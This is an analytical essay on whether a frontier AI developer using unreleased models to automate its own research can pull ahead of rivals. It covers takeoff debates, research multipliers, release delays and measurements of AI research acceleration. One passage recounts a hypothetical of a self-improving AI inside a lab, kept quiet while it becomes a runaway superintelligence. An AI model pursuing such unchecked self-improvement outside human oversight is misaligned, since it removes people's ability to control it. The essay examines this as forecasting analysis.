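# Whether a developer with automated AI research can escape the pull of competition

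## The competition argument and the challenge from automated research

Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the best current capability. They hire from the same pool of researchers, buy chips from a few suppliers, seek funding from many of the same investors and read the same papers. One argument for gradual AI progress, called competitive smoothing here, holds that rivalry over these shared inputs keeps progress in small steps and prevents any developer from getting far ahead for long.

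AI systems that do AI research cast doubt on the competition argument. A developer can use its best unreleased model for its own research before any rival can use that model or build an equally good one. If the model makes research much more productive, and rivals cannot buy, hire or copy the advantage in time to matter, then the developer has a private input, which an argument based on shared inputs does not cover. Whether the whole field speeds up does not settle whether one developer pulls away from the others.

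### What AI research consists of

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does better on its data and tasks. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a customer or write a program. Training, inference and the experiments that researchers use to test new ideas all need compute, the computing capacity that specialised chips supply. A chip doing one of these jobs is not available for the others.

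An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It issues a command, reads what the computer returns and chooses its next action, sometimes repeating this for hours or days. This lets a model do research as well as advise on it.

AI researchers pick a question, design an experiment, write the code, run it on a modest number of chips and interpret the result. They then decide which of the many changes they have tested to include in the next large training run, which is expensive and slow to repeat. Automated AI research is AI systems doing any of this work, from coding to choosing experiments, and some stages can be automated long before others. Agents that write code in minutes don't shorten an experiment that needs two weeks of chip time. A developer's research multiplier (how many times faster its research advances with agents than without them) can therefore be much smaller than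 the speed-up on a single task.

### Gradual or sudden, shared or local

People who study the future of AI call the transition from AI of modest importance to AI that transforms the world "takeoff". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay on his blog, that a slightly worse version of a powerful system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and it will already change the world a great deal. In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long expected a sudden takeoff, went through the essay passage by passage and then debated it with Christiano in a chat; the transcript is Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

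Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is slightly misleading, since a world economy that doubles in four years is growing several times faster than today's. He based his forecast of a slow takeoff on investment. If someone can raise a given sum to train a system able to take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier it was worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum for a system that would only transform the world, and to collect the profits in between.

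Yudkowsky mainly objected that a precursor with nearly all of a technology may have almost none of its effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but can't build spaceships. A nuclear pile's reaction dies down if each neutron produces 0.999 successors but grows exponentially if each produces 1.001. Christiano answered that if some system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one would have done so over a month, years before. They ended the September chat without agreeing on a bet that could test their disagreement before any such explosion.

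Neither the four-year doubling nor the neutron pile is about who would own the fast-improving system. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already argued about that question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again on a stage in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected what he called FOOM. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, "a fast, local increase in capability", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours.

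Hanson accepted that AI growth could be very fast, but he doubted that it would be local, meaning confined to one project. *Test Near, Apply Far* (Hanson 2008) argues for approaching remote questions only with concepts that have proved themselves on familiar ones. Growth in human history had jumped with farming and again with industry, and both times the gains had spread. He therefore expected the next jump to be worldwide too, unless there was some new barrier to sharing information, more like the one between humans and chimpanzees. In his closing post he asked readers to imagine many AI developers with real customers, common standards and shared content. The sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, but he found it hard to picture one project "zooming vastly ahead of others".

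Yudkowsky expected locality for a technical reason. AI projects in 2008 had incompatible designs, so an improvement to one system would be of little use in another, and the compounding gains from it would stay with the project that made it. This reason is weaker now, because frontier developers build on closely related architectures, and a training technique that works for one has a fair chance of working for another. That is closer to the world Hanson described. Automated research gives a different reason to expect locality. Even if an improvement would work just as well for other developers, its owner gets to use it first.

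*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says "the gradualist torch has passed" from Hanson to Christiano, but Christiano did not adopt all of Hanson's arguments. Hanson argued mostly about sharing and Christiano mostly about investment, and competitive smoothing needs both.

### The premises of competitive smoothing

Put together from these writings, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many funded rivals pursue any improvement that would be profitable.
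2. They draw their talent, chips, capital and ideas from common markets.
3. No rival holds a large multiple of what the others hold.
4. Discoveries leak quickly.
5. So leads stay small.

The full argument is a reconstruction, and some of its steps have firmer support in the original texts than others. The premise about funded rivals is Christiano's own. In the chat with Yudkowsky, he said that large jumps come in areas where few people have spent much money, and that an AI project near the critical point would be competing with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars in total. He added that the easy gains at the leading edge are already gone. But he said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, because rivals would not have had time to explore the possibilities.

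Yudkowsky, who opposed Christiano's view, restated this premise in a much stronger form. He took their disagreement to be about whether the path to powerful AI can contain a secret, meaning a route on which somebody spends $1 billion before anyone else has spent $100 million. For there to be no such secrets, many powerful actors would have to know the right path, know how profitable it would be, and already be investing in it. Yudkowsky thought most technologies had not developed like that. Christiano's own claim was about what is typical, and he conceded in the same conversation that a developer could still pull ahead of an industry investing hundreds of billions, though it would be hard.

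The premise that companies buy their inputs in common markets is mostly an inference from Christiano's writing. He expected investment to grow until the supply of skilled labour limited it, and he expected a boom to bid up the prices of the inputs to chip manufacturing. Both expectations presuppose that companies compete for the same people and equipment. The premise that no company has many times the resources of its rivals is also a reconstruction. It is implicit in his picture of one project against a vast industry, and the conclusion does not follow without it, because a company with ten times the chips of its nearest rival could lead by a wide margin even in a perfectly open market.

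Hanson expected natural leaks of information and shared sources, both encouraged by common standards, to limit inequality among developers. He added that developers afraid of losing the race could swap shares in one another or agree to exchange certain information. Yudkowsky gave leaks less weight. When Hanson remarked that a two-year takeoff might be visible after one year, leaving the world a year to stop it, Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but had been done before.

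Even without automated research, the competition argument is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky pointed to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which held an advantage over rivals that were also investing billions, and to Intel before it. In 2021 Christiano himself estimated that Nvidia's lead in AI chips let it charge a tenfold markup. He thought the lead would erode, and said it existed because the market had been too small to give competitors much reason to challenge Nvidia. That is a fair defence of the premise about profitable improvements, but it also implies that rivals may need years to respond after a market becomes large.

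### Where automated research breaks the chain

As long as people do the research, a developer that wants more of it has to hire from the same talent market as its rivals. If it uses agents built on an unreleased model instead, rivals can't bid for that labour. They can still bid for the chips the agents run on, so automation takes only some of the research inputs off the market.

The premise about multiples fails in a less obvious way. Two developers can be equal in staff, chips and money and still differ in how much research they get from them. Suppose the first has an internal model that gives it a research multiplier of 2, while the second makes do with an older model and a multiplier of 1.5. Suppose also that the release delay, the time between the first developer's internal use of the model and its rivals' access to it or to an equal, is six months. In that time the first developer completes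 twelve months' worth of unassisted research and the second completes nine. They started level, and three months of research at the old pace now separate them. In general, as long as the multipliers hold steady,

added lead = (leader's multiplier − rival's multiplier) × release delay.

With multipliers of 1.2 and 1.1 and a delay of two months, the added lead is about six days. Any developer that uses a better model before its rivals do will gain some lead this way, but how much is an empirical question. At the low end, nobody outside the two companies would notice it.

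Automation also makes leaks somewhat less useful to rivals. Employees still change jobs, and products still reveal something about how they were made, but discoveries take time to spread this way. If a discovery takes six months to reach rivals and the leader's research has doubled in speed, the discoveries that have not yet leaked would have taken the leader a year to make at its old pace.

The premise about funded rivals holds up best, and it gives Christiano a good reply. Automating research is a profitable improvement, so every frontier developer will pursue it. His forecast already accounted for automated research. He told Yudkowsky that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress, and that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He was measuring the output of the whole field, including the effect of bottlenecks.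 In the formula, rivalry could keep the difference between the two multipliers small no matter how large both became.

The reply doesn't explain why the difference would stay small. Christiano's doublings describe the whole field, and a field can double its pace while one member contributes most of the gain. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky sketched a case in which an AI inside DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, begins by tentatively helping to build smaller AIs. Its successor works on itself and does so substantially better, and the excited developers give the project ten times the computing power while debating whether to tell anyone. He offered this as one of many possible paths, and it ends in a runaway superintelligence, but the early steps require only that a developer use its own tool and keep quiet about it for a while.

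Automation also challenges a basic premise of the investment argument. In *Takeoff speeds*, the builder of the weaker system earns six months of profits, presumably by selling what the system can do, which gives everyone else some access to it. But a developer whose model is good at AI research can also use it for its own research, which earns nothing immediately and gives rivals no access.

### Small steps and small leads

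Competitive smoothing combines two conclusions, that the frontier moves in small steps and that no developer gets far ahead. Christiano's arguments support the first much better than the second, because the slightly worse system that comes before a better one may belong to the same company.

A developer might finish a somewhat better internal model every month, use each one to help build the next, and release a model only once a year. Its internal progress would be gradual, but customers would see a year's progress at once. A rival with equal resources that relied on released models for its own automated research would be using a tool up to a year out of date. The developer's lead would then grow a little each month, even though its progress was gradual.

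Something like the first half of this picture came up in a 2021 discussion of Codex, OpenAI's early coding model. Yudkowsky thought Codex was surprisingly good compared with the next-best assistant, and clarified that he meant the best one already deployed, not OpenAI's earlier internal prototypes. Christiano's view, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's, was that the usefulness of such systems would rise smoothly, while the size of the visible steps would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release them.

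A large step can also occur without giving any developer a lead. For example, a single published technique might sharply improve every developer's AI within weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. That forecast is about the pace of technology, and it would hold both in Hanson's world of shared growth and in one where a single company made most of the advances.

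A jump in capability when a model is released is therefore poor evidence that its developer leads its rivals. The jump shows how far the developer had moved ahead of publicly available models, but rivals may have had equally good unreleased models. Measuring a lead requires comparing each company's best internal system on the same day, and outsiders seldom see those systems.

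## Which research inputs a developer can keep to itself

An unreleased model, or anything else that makes research more productive, is a private input only if it passes three tests.

1. Exclusion: can the owner keep rivals from using it?
2. Substitution: can rivals buy or build something that does nearly the same job?
3. Duration: does the exclusion last long enough for the owner to get noticeably ahead?

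The tests correspond to the terms in the formula for added lead. Exclusion and substitution determine the difference between the two multipliers, since a rival with a good substitute does research almost as fast as the leader. Duration is the release delay. An input can do very well on two tests and still add no lead, as when outsiders cannot access a model for a year but the nearest rival has one just as good.

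### From researchers to research logs

| Input | Can the owner exclude rivals? | Can rivals get a substitute? | How long does exclusion last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human talent | Only from its current staff | Yes, by hiring other people | Until somebody makes a better offer |
| Chips | Yes, from the chips it holds | Yes, if suppliers have stock | As long as the lease or the chip |
| Capital | Yes, from money it has raised | Yes, from other investors | Until the next funding round |
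| Published ideas | No | They don't need one | No time at all |
| Unpublished methods | Yes, but they leak | By reinventing them | Months, sometimes over a year |
| Logs of past experiments | Yes | By repeating the experiments | Years, with falling value |
| Unreleased model | Yes, barring theft | By using their own best model | The release delay |

Competitive smoothing was built on talent, chips and capital, and a developer can't keep any of them to itself because competitors can get equivalents. Frontier developers routinely offer pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. Such offers show that good researchers are scarce, but also that competitors can hire them. Chips are a less clear case, because a developer that leases a data centre for three years keeps everyone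 else out of it for that time. But suppliers sell the same chips to its competitors, and every frontier developer was expected to have hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips before long, according to the essay. One company can still have an advantage in the number of chips it owns.

Unpublished methods can pass all three tests for a while. The best-documented example is OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first results that made him confident about scaling up this kind of training came in mid-2023. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024, so it had more than a year to develop the method before anyone outside could study a product made with it.

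Rivals can also learn of a technique before the product that uses it is released. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that had improved Astra, then a forthcoming OpenAI model. Rivals who read about a technique can't necessarily reproduce it, but they know what to investigate.

Most methods are less conspicuous than these. Hyperdimensional cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers improve a developer's efficiency about fourfold each year. The improvement comes from many small changes to model architectures, training data and software tools, and a rival that learned of one would not benefit much.

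Anthropic evidently considers the whole collection worth protecting. In 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is good evidence of what Anthropic believes about its secrets, but weaker evidence of how much a rival would gain from them, since companies have other reasons not to publish internal data.

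Logs of past experiments may be the most private research input. They record many changes that researchers tried, most of which presumably didn't work, and there is no market for them. An employee who leaves remembers some of the lessons but can't legally take the logs, so a rival has to use its own chips and time to learn the same things. Automation probably makes logs more valuable, because an agent can search through years of old results that no human researcher would have time to read. But logs lose value as they age, because a result from a small model two years ago may not hold for a large one today.

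An unreleased model can do some of the work of skilled researchers, but its owner controls it like a trade secret. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of frontier company staff, academics and officials. It concludes that companies often use new models to advance AI research before releasing them. One participant from a frontier company had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (automatically scored practice tasks for training future models), far more than he could have made by himself. A company can keep such environments private after releasing the model that produced them, so the model may continue to add to its owner's lead after release.

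### Cases that are hard to classify

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes between internally deployed and unreleased models. A model is internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also buy it. Unreleased models are those that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can use. A model that goes on sale the same day the developer's own researchers start using it is therefore internally deployed but not unreleased.

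A developer may still get more out of its own model than customers do. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), frontier companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal research system might also run code on company servers and modify production systems, while customers get metered access through a fixed interface. Toner and colleagues add that staff know their own model's strengths and weaknesses unusually well. But most of these privileges give a developer little advantage over rival frontier developers, which can run their own models on their own servers just as freely.

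A model withheld for months is the clearest example of a private input. But a rival may build an equally capable model without releasing or announcing it, so the developer could lose its advantage and not know.

Anthropic gave only approved customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's abilities and risks, attributes this decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic offered access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Outsiders were therefore using the model, but only Anthropic could legitimately use it to develop better AI.

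Restricting access to a model protects a research lead only if the restriction covers AI research, and the restrictions on later Mythos models probably leave most of that help available to rivals. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. In the current 5.2 generation, Mythos requires approval, but anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* cites the risks of making models this capable generally available. However, a rival that wants help with its training code doesn't need help with hacking or virology, so it can probably get most of what it wants from Fable.

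Contracts are a weaker barrier. A developer could sell its best model to everybody but forbid customers to build competing models with it. Rivals that broke this rule might be hard to catch, since debugging a training program looks much like debugging any other program. Large companies with a lot to lose in court would be more likely to comply than small ones abroad, so the rule could keep the model out of some rivals' research but not others'.

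Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't keep it from rivals. A laboratory with 500 chips still lacks the compute to run the thousands of copies that a frontier developer could. Open weights matter more for the substitution test, because they set a minimum capability for the tools available to rivals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. A company with plenty of chips and no good model of its own could therefore automate its research with tools only a few months behind the best publicly released models. It could be much further behind closed models that nobody outside their developers has tested.

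### How long developers keep models to themselves

Frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Exact dates are scarce, and those that exist don't all measure the same thing.

*How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about what insiders at AI companies know, gives two older examples of long delays. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, about seven months before releasing the model, and it kept o1 secret for ten months. Neither figure is quite a release delay, because a model fresh from pretraining is not yet a useful research assistant, and the essay doesn't show when OpenAI's researchers began to rely on either model.

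Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026, after checking its behavior for 24 hours, and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a March poll in which 130 employees from its research teams estimated how much more they produced with the model, so research staff were using it during that time. Other developers went without the model for at least those six weeks. The figure is a minimum because the partners who got the model in April could use it only for cybersecurity. It is not known whether a rival already had something as good.

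Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used inside their companies before release, according to the updated text of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). OpenAI was still preparing safeguards for Astra's release when it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. Astra had a standard price by 29 September, when OpenAI advertised a new model at one-fifth of that price. Astra therefore went on sale within four weeks of the safeguards post, but the public dates don't show when OpenAI began using it internally, which could have been much earlier.

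A Redwood Research essay argues that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them, largely because of competition. If so, competition still shortens the time a developer can keep a new model as a private research input.

More recent events fit that view poorly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told Mills in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the companies wanted to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, while others doubted that the companies should train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow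 down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. They were more divided on whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, most often because release would help competitors, and 4 expected public release. The sample is small and probably not typical, since most of the 182 people invited were not interviewed, and the interviewers found some of those they invited by searching for papers on self-improving AI.

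One interviewee, a doctoral student, described an arrangement that would make release dates misleading. A company could train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models made by distillation, which means training them on the large model's outputs. Customers would see frequent launches, but the company would keep its best model to itself at least until a rival built one as good.

The capability gap between internal and public models is even harder to establish than the delay. Mills doesn't quantify "far more powerful", but she points to results in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. These proofs are only indirect evidence of how well the models can do AI research, which depends on slow experiments as well as reasoning.

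In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's study of Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that progress has kept accelerating when internal models are included. Someone who looked only at public models, he writes, could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. This suggests that public models show a developer's progress late and understate its acceleration.

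Outside evaluators see somewhat more than the public does, but developers set the conditions. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR later studied the company for 11 weeks, but even then it did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a "significant information gap" about how companies use AI internally, and Toner and colleagues call the information that companies publish about automated research patchy and voluntary.

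The evidence on release delay therefore consists of one exact starting date, a few retrospective estimates and a lot of testimony, much of it anonymous. Even a full set of launch histories would not show when each rival first had an equally capable model internally.

The gap can also widen while the delay stays the same, because faster research fits more progress into the same number of weeks. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* predicts a widening gap for a similar reason as capabilities accelerate, and says some important systems may never be released.

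### If every rival has one

A long delay still gives a developer no lead if every serious competitor has a similar model that it also keeps private.

The evidence fits this objection fairly well. Hyperdimensional describes America's major frontier developers as all automating large parts of their research at once. Mills heard about powerful unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so at least two companies seem to be in the same position.

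Rival developers are unlikely to be exactly level, because they finish models at different times. If one company has a multiplier of 2 and its rival 1.5 for three months, the first gains a lead of a month and a half of research, measured at the old pace. If the rival then finishes a new model and the multipliers swap for the next three months, the first company loses that lead, and neither has escaped the competition. So the objection can still hold when timing is uneven, as long as the companies' turns ahead are about equally long and productive.

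The expectation that companies will take turns in the lead is weaker if a company can use its turn to make its next one come sooner. Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the companies furthest ahead are also the most able to increase their lead, because they can automate their scarcest and most valuable labour first. Their argument is about incentives and feedback, and no measurements support it yet. It also requires a slightly better model to help the leader more than the rival's own model helps the rival in the meantime.

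Rivals with equally good automated researchers may still get unequal amounts of research out of them. A company with twice as many chips can run more agents and test more of their ideas, and one with better experiment logs can give its agents more to work from.

The objection also applies only to the few companies that have such a model. Suppose three developers have multipliers of 2, while everyone else uses models that anyone can buy or download for free and has a multiplier of 1.5. The three could stay level with one another for years while the rest fell further behind every month. Competitive smoothing would then depend on three developers instead of the many funded rivals assumed in the original argument.

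Even among those three, a company that fell behind would have more trouble recovering than before automation, because it couldn't buy the leader's unreleased model. It would have to build an equally good one with its own weaker tools, or wait until the leader's model or the ideas behind it became available.

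## How much AI agents speed up the developer that runs them

Nobody can observe how fast a developer's research would have gone without agents, so every estimate of how much agents speed up research starts from something easier to measure.

The published figures measure four different things. Agent hours show how much work a company gives its agents, including work that produces nothing useful. Lines of code measure the output of that work, but a company can write a lot of code and learn little from it. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research, although a hundred badly chosen experiments may be less useful than a single good one. Capability gained, meaning how much better the models get in a year, matters most to a rival, but it also depends on how many chips the company has.

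### Why a tenfold speed-up shrinks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Agents speed up 80 days of the work tenfold but don't speed up the other 20, which are spent choosing experiments and waiting for training runs. The project then takes 28 days, 8 for the accelerated work and 20 for the rest, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents did their share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 5.

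This limit is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Once s is large, p matters more. Doubling the agents' speed to twenty times would cut the project from 28 days to 24. Extending the original tenfold speed-up to half of the remaining work would cut it to 19. An agent that chooses experiments well might therefore help more than one that writes code twice as fast.

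Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they do more of the tasks that have become faster, for example by running ten variants of an experiment instead of two. The true speed-up is therefore larger than the formula gives, but counts of code and experiments overstate it, because the extra variants are usually worth less than the first two.

### Hours, experiments and code

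OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher in the company's research organisation made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

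That doesn't mean OpenAI's research went four times faster, because running time includes hours spent on dead ends, and three agents working in parallel can't speed up a series of steps that each depend on the one before.

The agents also needed a lot of steering. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

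In August, OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since the data began in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, and more chips would allow more experiments even without agents. The company expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

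As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In its March poll of research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

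Anthropic's tests show why the gains vary so much across research tasks. In one, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. To test judgment, Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, and asked models what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Because the researcher had already chosen badly at these moments, the result doesn't show that the model has better judgment than researchers in general.

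Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from the company's internal data and expected Claude to be leading its research by mid-2027. If he is right, people were still leading most of that research in late 2026.

Staff estimates like the fourfold figure have a poor record. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then and the speed-up is now large, but randomised trials, the best way to measure it, have become unreliable. METR (2026) reported in February that many more developers had declined to take part in a repeat of the trial because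 they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so their absence would make the measured speed-up too small.

METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### From eight times the code to a multiplier

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that the code figure is more informative than it seems. He estimated researcher uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher gets done in total. This differs from the research multiplier, which also depends on compute.

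Kwa began with the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use to combine two inputs into one output. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, the formula makes research output proportional to the square root of code times the square root of everything else. If agents have helped only with coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, so Kwa tried other degrees. The results barely changed:

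| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for thinking and discussion, researchers would use faster coding mostly to free up time for those. They would merge eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also leave them a lot of spare time. If code is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all day coding, so a much smaller speed-up would explain the same increase. The two effects almost cancel when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to eight.

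Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, with no substitution between tasks. Under this assumption, if half the work is coding and agents help only with that half, total output and the amount of code can each at most double, so an eightfold increase in either is impossible.

The estimate is less robust to other assumptions. If coding took up only 30% of researchers' time before AI, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives 1.9 instead of 2.8. Agents may write more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Kwa corrected for a factor of 1.83, allowed for agents speeding up important code less than routine code, and got an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also produce tools that add little to the research and that they would never have bothered to write by hand. They may spend more time on coding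 because it has become more fun.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and METR published the piece among its *Notes*, which it describes as rough updates and speculation. METR (2026) was more cautious the same month, writing that code production is difficult to map to research productivity.

An uplift above 2 can still give a research multiplier below 2. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 gives a multiplier of about 1.8, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 gives about 1.7. Agents would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research. This may explain why Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress when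 its staff were reporting fourfold gains.

### METR's measurement of capability at Anthropic

METR's autumn study of Anthropic started from the models' performance, so it did not have to infer research progress from code output. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, including those of unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on compute, headcount and AI use.

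According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic had made progress that would have taken about two years at the earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. These estimates cover only well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than open-ended work.

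The 1.9 covers everything that changed at Anthropic, not only its use of agents, so it isn't a research multiplier. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its level in the earlier period, when staff already had some help from AI. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted it. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

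The result was higher than many informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

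One rival explanation is that Anthropic had more compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes the chips used to train a final model from those used for experiments. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test would also want more chips for experiments. If Anthropic increased labour and experimental compute in proportion, Greenblatt's weights would divide the credit 55 to 45 between them. AI's share of the acceleration would then fall from 80% to 44%, and experimental compute would account for 36%.

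Tadepalli infers this increase from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's accounts. The calculation also assumes that compute doesn't get more expensive as the company uses more of it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that Tadepalli thinks this assumption is probably false. If costs rise steeply, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI would account for more of the speedup.

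The same question affects estimates of how much faster the researchers themselves have become. Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the study. She reasoned that because progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace on their own. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. She raised this to roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

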